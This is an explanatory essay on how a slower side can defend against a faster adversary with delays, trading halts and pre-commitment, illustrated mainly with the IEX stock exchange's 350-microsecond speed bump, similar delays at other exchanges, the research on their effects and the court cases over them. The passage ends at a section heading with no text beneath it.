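# Speed bumps, circuit breakers and tripwires: defending against a faster adversary without matching its speed

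## What a speed advantage is and how a slower side can blunt it

One side in a contest has a speed advantage when it can notice, think or act faster than the other. The slower side can try to catch up, or it can change the contest so that speed matters less. It can do this by making everyone wait, stopping all activity when something looks wrong, or committing beforehand to a response that a fast opponent can't prevent. Stock exchanges, armies and payment systems have tried versions of these methods, which might also help people deal with AI systems that act much faster than they do.

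In rock-paper-scissors a speed advantage can decide everything. Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015), in *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*, describe a robot hand that always beats people at the game. It doesn't predict anything. A camera checks the player's hand every 2 milliseconds, and a program works out from the outline of the fingers which shape is coming. A person takes about 60 milliseconds to form the shape. The robot hand starts moving about 30 milliseconds in and finishes within another 30, so the two hands arrive more or less together and the player can't see that the robot went second. (The authors report these timings and no tally of games, so the "100% winning rate" in their subtitle describes the design more than a track record.)

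Nobody can outguess a rock-paper-scissors player who picks at random, so over many games she wins about as often as she loses. She loses every game to this robot only because her hand moves slowly enough for it to see her choice and respond. If both players instead write their choices on slips of paper and turn them over together, the robot's speed no longer helps it, and it wins a third of the games, loses a third and draws the rest.

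### Three kinds of speed

The robot's advantage is in *reaction speed*, which is how soon a party can act after something changes. A driver who brakes half a second sooner when the car ahead stops has a faster reaction speed. *Throughput* is how many actions a party can take in a given time. A supermarket with eight open tills serves more shoppers per hour than one with two, even if every cashier scans at the same pace. *Deliberation speed* is how much thinking a party can do in a given time. If two tenants have ten minutes to read the same lease, one may work through every clause while the other is still on page two.

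Something can have one of these kinds of speed without the others. A mousetrap reacts in milliseconds, but it acts only once and doesn't think. The different kinds also call for different defenses. A one-second delay on each hand's movement would ruin the robot's game, because its response would be visibly late. The same delay on every telephone call wouldn't stop a machine that dials ten thousand numbers an hour, because all the calls would still go through a second later. A fast thinker may even benefit from a delay, because it can use the extra time better than anyone else.

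Quick reactions are also different from quick movements. The physicist Niels Bohr wondered why the gunslinger who draws first in Westerns loses, and suggested that people move faster when they react than when they choose the moment themselves. Welchman, Stanley and colleagues (2010), in *The quick and the dead*, tested this on pairs of volunteers who raced through three button presses with no starting signal, so one person went first and the other responded. In the first experiment, with ten people, the same person moved about 21 milliseconds faster when reacting, or around 9 percent, as Bohr had suggested. But noticing the opponent and getting started took 207 milliseconds on average, so reactors rarely won. The study was small and tested only button pressing, but the delay was about ten times the time gained, which leaves a lot of room for error. The important measure for a defender is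 *latency*, the whole time between an event and the moment the defender's response to it takes effect.

The best-known argument that the faster side wins comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. He described conflict as a cycle, called the OODA loop, in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides, acts, and then observes the results. In his briefing slides, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop, so that the adversary's picture of events no longer matches what is happening.

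The rule that the shorter loop always wins is too strong, and Boyd's followers mostly disown it. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, insists that Boyd never claimed that getting through the loop faster gives a decisive advantage. That is a little hard to reconcile with Boyd's slides, which do recommend a faster tempo "in order to win", but it fits the much more complicated diagram he drew near the end of his life. Richards also quotes the British officer Jim Storr, who calculated that an army division's loop should take at least 36 hours, with at least 12 for planning and 24 for execution. Divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that, because armies observe, orient and act continuously instead of finishing one step before starting the next. *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (Luft, 2023) shows that haste can also do harm, with the example of General MacArthur, whose rush into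 North Korea in 1950 drew China into the war and led to several defeats.

In the same slides, Boyd writes about compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. This is the part of his work that is useful to a slower side, which may be able to slow its adversary even if it can't speed itself up.

### The timing condition

People who guard nuclear material calculate whether they can respond to an intruder in time. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, compares the intruder's timeline with the guards'. The guards can interrupt the intruder only if their response takes less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. They can fail because the alarm comes late, the barriers are too weak, or they are slow to arrive.

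The same reasoning covers surprise moves of any sort. A surprise move succeeds if the attacker finishes it before the defender has detected it, decided what to do and acted. In symbols, the attacker wins when

$$M < D + C + A$$

where $M$ is the time the move takes from start to finish, $D$ is the time until the defender detects it, $C$ is the time the defender takes to choose a response, and $A$ is the time the response takes to work. The right-hand side is the defender's latency.

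Winn Schwartau's version for computer security is written from the defender's side as P > D + R, meaning protection has to last longer than detection and reaction combined. In his example, a jewelry store's alarm and the police together need 121 seconds, so the store loses its jewels if the window holds for only 120. Schwartau's reaction time includes both deciding and acting, but it helps to separate them because a defender can do only the deciding in advance.

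Which of these terms hurts the defender most varies widely. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes how an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. Detecting the hijack was easy because he told ground control himself, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

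In computer break-ins the main problem is usually detection. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time in a public database of security incidents, and discovery took 198 days on average. Only five cases recorded exactly how long the thieves took to get the data out, which ranged from two days to two months. In the four that allow a comparison, the thieves got the data out before anyone noticed. Four cases are far too few to generalize from, and thefts that victims never notice go unreported. But slowing an intruder by an hour doesn't help a company that needs half a year to detect him.

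### How each defense changes the sum

In a hypothetical contest, an attacker needs 60 seconds to complete a move. The defender needs 20 seconds to detect it, 50 to decide and 10 to act. That totals 80 seconds, so the defender loses by 20.

| Defense | Attacker finishes at | Response takes effect at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 80 s | Attacker first by 20 s |
| 30-second delay on the attacker only | 90 s | 80 s | Defender first by 10 s |
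| 30-second delay on both sides | 90 s | 110 s | Attacker first by 20 s |
| Five-minute halt, starting at 20 s | 360 s | 330 s | Defender first by 30 s |
| Pre-committed response | 60 s | 30 s | Defender first by 30 s |
| Tripwire force | 60 s | 80 s | Attacker first by 20 s, at a higher price |

A *delay*, or speed bump, is a fixed or random wait that someone imposes on an action before it takes effect. It adds to the time an attacker needs, but whether that helps depends on who else has to wait. An *unequal delay* spares some parties, usually the defender. An *equal delay* slows every party's messages alike. If the defender's response has to pass through the same queue, a 30-second delay adds 30 seconds to both sides, and the defender gains nothing. The American stock exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, and the effect depends on which parties' messages are delayed.

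Delay also has to come after the first detection to help the response, as the IAEA, the international nuclear watchdog, notes in its guidance on protecting nuclear sites. If the attacker in the example spends his extra 30 seconds before he is detected, detection comes 30 seconds later and he still wins by 20 seconds. In the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, the "time race" likewise starts when a sensor trips, and barriers are meant to add to the intruder's time from then on.

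Aragon uses the term "critical detection point" for the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. In the example, the defender needs a total of 60 seconds to decide and act, so with no delay it would have to notice the move the instant it began just to tie. With a 30-second delay after detection, any alarm in the first 30 seconds is early enough.

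A *halt*, or circuit breaker, stops all activity for a set time when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. (AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for an unrelated way of training models.) A *trigger* is the observable condition that sets off a halt or any other response prepared in advance. During a halt, neither side can act, but both can still think. In the example, the trigger trips at 20 seconds, as soon as the defender could have detected the move. The defender uses the pause to decide, and when activity resumes it needs 10 seconds to act, while the attacker needs another 40. The five-minute halt is longer than necessary here, since anything over 20 seconds would have been enough.

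The trigger for a pause has to trip before the attacker is done, so it can only depend on something a machine can measure quickly. An attacker who knows the limit can try to stay just under it. The attacker can also think during the pause, so if it thinks much faster than the defender, a five-minute pause might help it more than the defender.

*Pre-commitment* means fixing a response in advance so that it is hard to withdraw when the moment comes. This removes the 50 seconds of deciding from the defender's response time, leaving only detection and action. The response must be hard to withdraw because a defender who could easily call it off would again have to decide during the attack, and the attacker could hope they would hesitate. But a false alarm also sets off the response, with nobody in a position to reconsider.

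A *tripwire force* consists of troops too few to stop an attack, placed where the attacker would have to fight them, so that the attack pulls their own state into the war. It is meant to counter a *fait accompli*, a gain that an attacker seizes and secures before the defender can respond, leaving the defender to accept the loss or start a damaging fight to reverse it. The force doesn't change the timing, so the attacker in the example still finishes 20 seconds early, but finishing first is worth less to him. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to him and he keeps it either way, but a war with the troops' home state would mean a loss of 30. Attacking is no longer worthwhile once he puts the chance of that war above one in three. Being faster doesn't change this calculation, but suspecting that the troops' government would prefer to let the matter go could.

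### Three questions for any such defense

Because these methods work on different parts of the problem, three specific questions about a real defense are more useful than asking only whether it "slowed things down".

A delay may blunt one kind of speed without blunting the others. A wait that removes the advantage of quick reactions can leave throughput unchanged, as with the dialing machine, and can make fast deliberation more valuable.

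Delaying an attack helps only if the defender will notice the attack and can do something about it. Holding the hijacked plane in the air for an extra hour would not have helped the Swiss Air Force, because its working day was still almost two hours away. The attacker may also be able to use the extra time better than the defender.

Delays and halts affect everyone who uses the exchange or payment system, almost none of whom are attacking anyone. Triggers also go off by mistake, which is why Aragon lists the rate of nuisance alarms among the measures of a detection system. A false alarm that triggers a halt wastes some time, but one that triggers a pre-committed response can start the fight the defender wanted to avoid.

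## The 350-microsecond delay at the IEX stock exchange

IEX, the Investors Exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, or about a third of a millisecond. A person wouldn't notice the delay, but it can determine which of two computers acts first. Rival exchanges had spent years making themselves faster, but IEX slowed down because some traders were using their speed to buy and sell at out-of-date prices.

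### Stale quotes

A *market maker* is a firm that continuously posts prices at which it will buy and sell. It might bid $49.95 for a share and offer one at $50.00, earning the five-cent difference, called the spread, when it both buys and sells. American stocks trade on many exchanges, so the firm posts its prices on several of them. If the share jumps to $50.10 on one exchange, the firm has to change its offers on the others. Until it does, each $50.00 offer is a *stale quote*, a price its owner hasn't updated since the market moved. A faster trader can buy at $50.00 and sell at $50.10 a moment later. This is *latency arbitrage*, or profiting by trading against stale quotes.

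Software makes the decisions on both sides, so the market maker's latency is mostly the time its messages spend traveling.

Rosenbaum (2026), in the federal appeals court opinion *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, cites an estimate by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that investors lose around $5 billion a year to latency arbitrage in one part of the world's securities markets. The judge took the figure from a law journal article whose author also filed a brief on IEX's side in the case, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

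Market makers take the direct losses and pass some of them on. A firm that expects fast traders to pick off its quotes will post a wider spread or offer fewer shares, so even investors that don't compete on speed, such as pension funds, get worse prices. One market maker told regulators that it spends at least $10 million a year to reduce these losses. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

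### What the coil does

Traders connected to IEX in Secaucus, New Jersey, three miles from the computer in Weehawken that matched buyers with sellers. *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection*, by Peng, Guo and Meng, describes how IEX put 38 miles of coiled optical fiber between the two. An order has to travel through the whole coil before it can trade.

According to Rosenbaum, information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey. Suppose a share's price rises on another exchange, and a fast trader there instantly sends IEX an order to buy the share at the old price. In the worst case for IEX, the order takes 185 microseconds to arrive and news of the price change takes 341.

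| Time after the price rises | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 185 microseconds | The order reaches IEX and buys at the old price | The order enters the coil |
| 341 microseconds | IEX learns the new price, too late | IEX learns the new price and begins repricing |
| 535 microseconds | | The order leaves the coil and finds the new price |

Without the coil the trader wins by 156 microseconds. With it, IEX has 194 microseconds to move the resting order to the new price. Even an order that reached Secaucus instantly would come out of the coil at 350 microseconds, just after the slowest news arrived. (IEX also needs some time to do the repricing. Peng and his co-authors report that it allowed 300 microseconds to learn of a price change and adjust its orders, and added 50 to be safe.)

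The delay works only because IEX doesn't apply it to its own incoming market data or its repricing of resting orders. If the data also had to go through the coil, IEX would receive the new price at 691 microseconds, and the trader would again be 156 microseconds ahead. The delay is therefore unequal, because it applies equally to all traders' orders but not to the exchange's repricing.

The coil doesn't help a market maker that updates its own quotes, because those updates go through the coil too. If an update takes 250 microseconds to reach Secaucus, it comes out at 600 microseconds, after the fast trader's order, which came out at 535. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, noted in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) that the delay by itself did not protect orders that IEX displayed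 publicly or hidden orders with a fixed price.

In 2020 IEX also delayed most outgoing messages, such as the notice that a trader's order had gone through. The main exception was the trade and quote information it sent to the public data feed. Rosenbaum, describing the system in 2026, mentions a delay only on incoming orders, so it isn't clear whether the outgoing delay still exists. The timeline above doesn't depend on it. An outgoing delay would serve a different purpose, reducing the head start that a trader who has just bought on IEX gets in racing to the other exchanges.

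### Orders that IEX reprices itself

The coil originally benefited *pegged orders*, whose prices follow the best prices in the country. An investor might, for example, ask to trade halfway between the highest bid and the lowest offer. IEX keeps the order hidden and updates its price whenever that bid or offer changes. It does this inside its own system, so the updates don't have to pass through the coil.

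The delay doesn't fully protect pegged orders, because a price usually doesn't change on every exchange at the same instant. Buyers bidding $50.00 may disappear from one exchange, then from another, until nobody is bidding that much. A fast trader who sees the first few go can sell to whoever still bids $50.00. At that moment $50.00 is still the best bid in the country, so IEX has no new price to move a pegged order to. IEX found that the share of its midpoint orders that traded just before the price moved against them rose from 3 percent in January 2014 to 11 percent in July.

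IEX responded with a signal that predicts when a price is about to change. Peng and colleagues trace its versions. The first, in November 2014, came on if at least three exchanges had dropped out of the best bid within 5 milliseconds, and it stayed on for 10. Later versions estimate a probability with a standard statistical formula,

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x'\beta}}$$

where $x$ records how many exchanges are at the best bid and the best offer and which have just joined or left, and $\beta$ is a set of weights that IEX estimates from past trading. The signal comes on when $F(x)$ reaches a cutoff. By March 2017 IEX was watching eight exchanges over the last millisecond, and the signal stayed on for 2 milliseconds at most. IEX chose the cutoff so that false alarms would be about as common as correct predictions. That would be a terrible rate for a burglar alarm, but all a false alarm did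 here was make some hidden orders a little less generous for 2 milliseconds. A hidden order to buy, for example, might normally rest a cent below the best bid but be willing to pay more. While the signal was on, IEX held it to the lower price.

Displayed quotes had no such protection until August 2020, when the SEC approved the *D-Limit order*, a displayed or hidden order whose stated price IEX changes when the signal comes on. If an investor is bidding $50.00 and the signal predicts that this price is about to fall, IEX lowers her bid to $49.99. A fast trader's order to sell, still traveling through the coil, arrives too late to get $50.00. The bid doesn't go back up when the signal turns off, and it loses its place in the queue, so a false alarm hurts her more than it hurts the owner of a pegged order.

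To justify the new order type, IEX gave the SEC figures for September 2019. The signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007 percent of regular trading hours, yet 33.7 percent of the orders seeking an immediate trade arrived in that time. That is nearly 5,000 times as many as if orders had arrived evenly. If stocks are weighted by how much they trade, the signal was on for 0.025 percent of the day, and the ratio is still above 1,300. Everyone trades more when prices are moving, so some of these orders may not have been latency arbitrage. But it is hard to hit 2-millisecond windows so often without very fast machines.

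Citadel Securities, a market maker and one of the largest high-speed traders, reported that 15 percent of the retail-related orders it sent to IEX in May 2020 to trade against resting orders arrived while the signal was on. Citadel suggested that it might be setting off the signal itself by sending parts of a large retail order to several exchanges at once. An anonymous commenter accused the firm of holding retail orders back until the signal was on. Either way, retail investors don't time their trades to the millisecond, so the 15 percent must come from how Citadel sends out its orders. If Citadel's explanation is right, the signal sometimes worsens the price for small investors who weren't trying to exploit anyone.

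### Effects on the market

IEX had been running as a private trading venue since October 2013. When it became a full exchange in 2016, it moved stocks over in alphabetical order by ticker symbol, which gave economists a natural experiment. A company's ticker has little to do with how its shares trade, so the stocks that had not yet moved give a good idea of what would have happened to the others without the change.

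Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, compared changes in stocks that had moved with changes in those that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and fell further for stocks that IEX had already traded heavily. Adverse selection, the loss a trader with a resting order suffers by trading with someone who knows more about where the price is going, also fell, as would be expected if fast traders were picking off fewer stale quotes.

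Prices reflected news better on average, but in the stocks with the most past trading on IEX, each price movement became a better predictor of the next. That can happen when prices take longer to absorb news.

Hu's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because IEX already used its coil when it was a private venue. In 2016, IEX's displayed prices joined the national system, in which brokers generally have to respect the best displayed price wherever it is. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) reports that Hu also studied 28 stocks in which IEX's trading system went dark and found no change in market quality. So the gains may have come more from putting a delayed exchange into the national system than from the coil itself. Hu worked for the SEC, which had approved the exchange, but that is no reason to think the alphabetical phase-in favored IEX. A Carnegie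 Mellon dissertation by Zhu (2022) used the same phase-in and also found better liquidity (it became easier to trade without moving the price) and less picking off of quotes, both on IEX and across the market. Because it studies the same event, it is only a partial check on Hu.

Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other major American exchanges, using trades from January to March 2017. For small and medium-sized companies, IEX had some of the lowest adverse selection. For large companies, the result depended on how long after each trade they measured the price, and IEX did better than most exchanges within the first 5 seconds. This is weaker evidence than the phase-in because traders choose where to send their orders, and IEX may attract people who are less dangerous to trade with. The data also predate the D-Limit order by more than three years, so they can't show whether it helps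 displayed quotes.

### Approval and the first lawsuit

IEX's application to become an exchange drew 474 comments. One difficulty was the national rule on best prices, which protects an exchange's quotes only if traders can get them "immediately". The SEC had interpreted that word to rule out any device that delays a trade on purpose. The SEC (2016) revisited this interpretation because of IEX and decided that a very small intentional delay was acceptable.

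IEX's original design for its router, which forwards orders to other exchanges, also drew many objections over who would have to wait. IEX changed the design so that the router would face the same 350-microsecond delay as an outside broker, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016). The SEC approved the exchange on June 17, 2016.

Citadel sued over the D-Limit order type and lost in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in 2022. The court found it persuasive that 24 percent of trading on IEX took place in the 0.007 percent of the day when the signal was on. It agreed with the SEC that latency arbitrage works like a surcharge on everyone else and that the new order type benefited the whole market.

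### The dispute over options

IEX then proposed an exchange for stock options, which are contracts that let their owner buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. American exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and similar securities but around 1.5 million options, so one change in a share's price can make hundreds or thousands of option quotes stale at once. Market makers supply more than 99 percent of the resting orders and quotes.

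IEX's options exchange has the same 350-microsecond delay and a new repricing tool. The tool compares options prices on other exchanges with the price of the underlying share, and when the two are far enough out of line, it predicts that the options price is about to move. If the move would hurt a market maker that has chosen to use the tool, IEX cancels or reprices that firm's quote. The SEC approved the plan in September 2025. Citadel, which handles about 30 percent of American options trading, asked the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the approval, but the court refused on May 29, 2026.

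Citadel argued that the quotes would be unreliable. Brokers have to send certain orders to the exchange with the best price, but on IEX that price might disappear while an order is in the coil. Rosenbaum, who wrote the opinion, answered that a firm "backs away" from a quote only if it refuses a trade after the exchange has matched the two sides, and IEX can't match an order that is still in the coil. On any exchange, an order that arrives after a market maker has changed a quote also misses the old price. The legal reasoning is neat, but a customer who sent her order while the good price was on the screen may still not get it.

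The other main complaint was favoritism. Only market makers registered with the exchange can use the tool, and it works in one direction. Suppose a firm offers an option at $2.00. IEX withdraws or raises the offer if the price is about to rise to $2.10, but leaves it alone if the price is about to fall to $1.90, so the next buyer pays ten cents too much. Citadel called this a "rigged game". Rosenbaum accepted that the tool treats market makers differently, but the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers have to keep posting prices on large numbers of options, a risk other traders don't carry, and the SEC expected them to pass on the benefit by offering better prices. Other exchanges already had tools that protect market makers, some of which cancel far more quotes at once.

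Citadel also said that the tool would subsidize firms that hadn't invested in faster technology. The court accepted the SEC's view that cheaper entry would bring in more market makers. Citadel further argued that other exchanges couldn't compete with the tool, but Rosenbaum pointed out that IEX had only about 3 percent of stock trading after years of using much the same system.

The SEC had less evidence for options than it had for stocks. IEX had no options trading to analyze, so the SEC relied on its experience with stocks and on letters from market makers, five of which described latency arbitrage in options as common and costly. IEX estimated that the tool would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the day on average, but up to 0.2 percent for certain options. Citadel wanted an estimate of the share of orders affected instead of the share of time, since ordinary investors might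 also trade most when prices are jumping. Rosenbaum replied that Citadel had offered no evidence for this. Citadel had offered some evidence about stocks in 2020, when 15 percent of its retail-related orders reached IEX while the signal was on.

The judges asked only whether the SEC had reached a reasonable conclusion. They didn't have to decide whether the delay makes markets better, and Rosenbaum wrote that the court need not say whether that conclusion was the best reading of the evidence.

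IEX (2025) had planned to open the options exchange by the end of March 2026. It opened on October 2, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles its trades. IEX scheduled the options to start trading in six batches, the last on October 30. Only the first batch traded in the opening week, so it is too early to tell whether market makers will offer better prices there. OCC (2026) also puts IEX's share of American stock trading at above 4 percent, or about 8.5 percent of trading on exchanges.

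## Which speed advantages an exchange delay removes and which it leaves

Several exchanges have followed IEX in delaying orders, by 350 microseconds to several milliseconds (a millisecond is 1,000 microseconds). They differ in whose orders they delay, which largely determines the delay's effect. Some of these delays protect market makers from fast traders but don't stop the fast traders from racing each other.

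### NYSE American's copy of IEX

NYSE American, the New York Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, introduced a 350-microsecond delay on July 24, 2017. Like IEX, it delayed everyone's orders but repriced hidden pegged orders immediately. It hoped to attract institutional investors who wanted to trade halfway between the bid and the offer. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) reports NYSE's own figures, which show that the exchange lost market share, its daily volume fell by 8 percent and its average spread grew by 40 percent. It dropped the delay in November 2019.

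These figures have no comparison group, so other changes in the market may explain part of the decline. But Zhu, who compared roughly two weeks of trading on each side of the launch, also found no significant improvement in liquidity or in how well prices reflected news. He suggests four differences from IEX that might explain this:

- NYSE American's computers were in Mahwah, 55 kilometers from Nasdaq's, while IEX's farthest major rival was 37 kilometers away. News could take about half as long again to arrive, leaving less of the 350 microseconds for repricing.
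- It paid traders to post orders, which IEX didn't.
- It had designated market makers, firms with a duty to keep trading going in particular stocks. They benefited most from the delay.
- It let traders rent space for their machines beside its own, which Zhu says effectively let them bypass the delay.

If Zhu is right about the last of these, NYSE American was selling an exemption to the traders it was trying to slow down. That seems the most damaging of the four, but Zhu doesn't test them separately.

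NYSE American may also have had less to gain from copying IEX than it seemed, because IEX's gains may have come from joining the national system, which NYSE American already belonged to.

### Who wins the race for a stale quote

Suppose a price has just moved, and a market maker is trying to cancel her stale quote while several traders try to trade against it. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, treat the time each message takes as random, with an exponential distribution, so a message that hasn't arrived is just as likely to arrive in the next instant however long it has already taken.

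The market maker's rate is $m$, so her cancellation takes $1/m$ on average, and the traders' rates sum to $L$. Each party's chance of arriving first is proportional to its rate, so without a delay one of the traders arrives first with probability $L/(L+m)$.

Now delay the traders by $D$ but not the market maker. A trader can win only if she still hasn't canceled after $D$, which has probability $e^{-mD}$. If she hasn't, the race effectively starts again from that moment, because the time she has already spent doesn't make her cancellation any more likely to arrive next. The probability that some trader wins is therefore

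$$P = e^{-mD}\,\frac{L}{L+m}$$

If the market maker and three traders each take a millisecond on average, then $m = 1$ and $L = 3$, and without a delay one of the traders wins 75 percent of the time. An unequal delay of 2 milliseconds reduces that chance to about 10 percent, and each further millisecond removes 63 percent of the remaining chance.

If the market maker has to wait too, she loses her head start and the factor $e^{-mD}$ disappears. The traders then win 75 percent of the time, however long the delay is. Aldrich and Friedman (2019), in *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging*, make the same point about IEX's coil, which by itself doesn't change the order in which messages arrive.

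Neither kind of delay changes the ranking among the traders. A trader with rate $\lambda_i$ wins with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{L}\,P$$

and its share of the traders' wins, $\lambda_i/L$, doesn't depend on $D$. If one of the three traders doubles its speed, its chance of winning rises from 25 to 40 percent without a delay, and from 3.4 to 5.4 percent with the unequal one. Either way it wins 60 percent more often than before. But if the stale quote is worth $100 to whoever gets it, the extra speed is now worth about $2 per race instead of $15.

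Zhu cites a study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill of 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange, in which races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds. A trader who enters a fixed delay 5 microseconds ahead is still 5 microseconds ahead when it ends.

The formula underestimates the protection a delay gives when the market maker can only be so late. An exponential distribution always leaves some chance of a very slow message, but IEX's delay is slightly longer than the slowest news takes to arrive, so it can protect a repriced order almost every time.

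A random delay can let a slower trader win. Suppose an exchange draws a separate delay for each order, evenly spread between 1 and 3 milliseconds. A trader who is always 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival would win every time with a fixed delay, but now wins only about 55 percent of the time. However, traders can send duplicate orders, so the random delay makes throughput more useful while making reaction speed less useful. A trader who sends two copies of an order will beat an equally fast rival who sends one copy two-thirds of the time. Le Moign notes that random delays can encourage this duplication.

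### Spending on speed in the laboratory

Trading firms don't publish what they spend on speed, so Khapko and Zoican ran an experiment with 56 students at the University of Toronto. The students played in groups of three, except for two groups of four, against a computer acting as the market maker. They played 32 rounds, the first four for practice. In each round the computer offered something worth 100 coins for free, and the student whose order arrived first won it, unless the computer canceled the offer before then.

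The students bought speed, so they didn't have to be quick themselves. Before each round they received 10 or 20 coins and decided how many to spend on faster orders, keeping the rest. An order took 5 seconds on average if a student spent nothing. Spending everything reduced this to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group's assigned technology. The computer also took 5 seconds on average to cancel. Some rounds had no delay, and the others had delays averaging 1, 3 or 5 seconds.

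| Type of delay | Share of budget spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Equal, fixed | 75.1% |
| Equal, random | 71.1% |
| Unequal, fixed | 60.3% |
| Unequal, random | 58.7% |

Unequal delays reduced spending by about 20 percent, while equal delays had no statistically significant effect. Making a fixed unequal delay about 2 seconds longer reduced spending by a further 8 percent. Random equal delays did not increase spending, although Khapko and Zoican had expected them to because a student might hope to draw a shorter delay than the others. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, reports the same main results from the 2021 journal version.

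A 20 percent cut is small, since by the formula a 5-second unequal delay should reduce the gain from being faster by 63 percent. But the whole budget was only 10 or 20 coins and the prize was 100, so speed could still be worth buying. Trading firms face very different costs, so the 20 percent is not a forecast of what they would do. The contrast between equal and unequal delays is more convincing, because the theory also predicts it.

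### Delays for one side only

In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying orders by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds. It exempted orders above a minimum size that waited on the exchange for someone to trade with them, so the delay fell mainly on "liquidity takers", traders who wanted to trade immediately against an order already there.

The exemption depends on what an order does, so a very fast firm can also benefit from it by posting quotes. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 10,000 shares and sends parts of the order to several exchanges. The parts that reach undelayed exchanges trade immediately. A fast market maker sees those trades and withdraws its offer on Alpha before the last part gets through the delay. The fund misses the price it saw, even though it wasn't exploiting a stale quote.

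Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found evidence of this problem. According to Zhu, they concluded that fast market makers gained at the expense of other market makers and that the market as a whole got worse. Le Moign puts the increase in spreads at 0.6 basis points, or 60 cents on a $10,000 trade. Anderson and colleagues studied the same event and found no harm to the wider market. The published version of their study reports a slight improvement, according to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, and frequent users of Alpha filled more of their orders.

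It is hard to tell which paper is right about the delay, because Alpha changed its fees and introduced the minimum order size at the same time. The new fees may have attracted small investors, who are safer for market makers to trade with. Both papers measure the effect of the whole redesign, so neither isolates the effect of the delay.

On June 3, 2019, Eurex, a German exchange for options and other derivatives, began delaying any order that would otherwise trade immediately, by 1 millisecond in German stock options and 3 milliseconds in French ones. The delay was longer for French options because French share prices had to come from near London, so market makers learned of changes later. The delay didn't apply to new quotes or cancellations.

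Le Moign compared French options on Eurex with those on its rival Euronext, which had no delay. For options traded on both exchanges, spreads on Eurex fell by 8.5 percent, and the amount on offer at the best prices rose by 17.3 percent. Fast traders also seemed to become less active on Eurex, though she could only infer this from trade timestamps. For options traded only on Eurex, she found less fast trading but no other significant effect. Perhaps market makers pass on their savings only when they have competition, but the Eurex-only group was also much smaller, so a real effect would have been harder to detect.

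The evidence on volume is less consistent. Le Moign's 2024 paper finds that volume fell by 5.1 percent on Eurex, but an earlier version found that it rose on both exchanges, and the French market regulator found no change. Eurex was evidently satisfied with the delay, because by February 2022 it had extended it to all its stock and index options.

The American exchange operator Cboe proposed a similar delay of 4 milliseconds for EDGA, one of its smaller stock exchanges. It wanted to stop traders from exploiting price differences between New York and Chicago, which are much farther apart than the New Jersey data centers. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020, saying Cboe hadn't shown that the delay wouldn't discriminate unfairly or that it was tailored closely enough to its purpose.

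Six months later the SEC approved IEX's D-Limit order, which also gives a resting order a head start. But IEX's delay was less than a tenth as long and applied to every trader, and IEX had trading data to support its case. The SEC would evidently accept an unequal delay if the exchange could show whom it was protecting and why.

### Traders who go elsewhere

A delay on one exchange doesn't stop a fast trader from using another. In *Order Flow Segmentation, Liquidity and Price Discovery*, Brolley and Cimon (2018) model two exchanges, one of which delays orders that take liquidity. Some traders can pay to learn a piece of news shortly before it becomes public. They prefer the undelayed exchange because the price on the delayed one may change before their orders execute. Market makers on the delayed exchange therefore face fewer informed traders and can offer narrower spreads, while spreads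 on the undelayed exchange widen.

In the model, the effect of a delay depends mainly on its length compared with how long the news stays private. If an opportunity lasts between 5 and 10 milliseconds, a delay of well under 5 does little to prevent its use, and one of more than 10 removes it. A 10-millisecond delay hardly affects a trader who has worked out something that others won't learn until tomorrow.

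In the 2018 version of Brolley and Cimon's paper, a delay makes investors as a whole worse off if few of them could become informed. If many could, it makes them better off, though prices tend to become less informative. Le Moign summarizes the published version as finding an overall loss, because waiting hurts ordinary investors on the delayed exchange. Brolley and Cimon also find that exchanges in their model choose delays that maximize their own trading volume, even when a different delay would improve both investors' welfare and the information in prices.

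Eurex's delay provides a partial test of the model. Fast trading seemed to increase on Euronext after the delay began, as expected. But spreads on Euronext fell by 7.2 percent, though the model predicts a rise. Le Moign suggests that the arriving fast traders may have increased competition there. The result also complicates her estimates, because an exchange affected by the delay can't be used to show what would have happened without it.

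An exchange that drives fast traders away can also lose business it wants. In 2016 the European exchange Aquis banned firms trading with their own money from taking liquidity, in effect giving them an infinite delay. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study by Qu that found spreads 11 percent narrower and twice as much on offer at the best European prices. Aquis later lifted the ban anyway, saying that without the fast traders' orders, liquidity had eventually fallen and trades had taken longer to complete.

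### Frequent batch auctions

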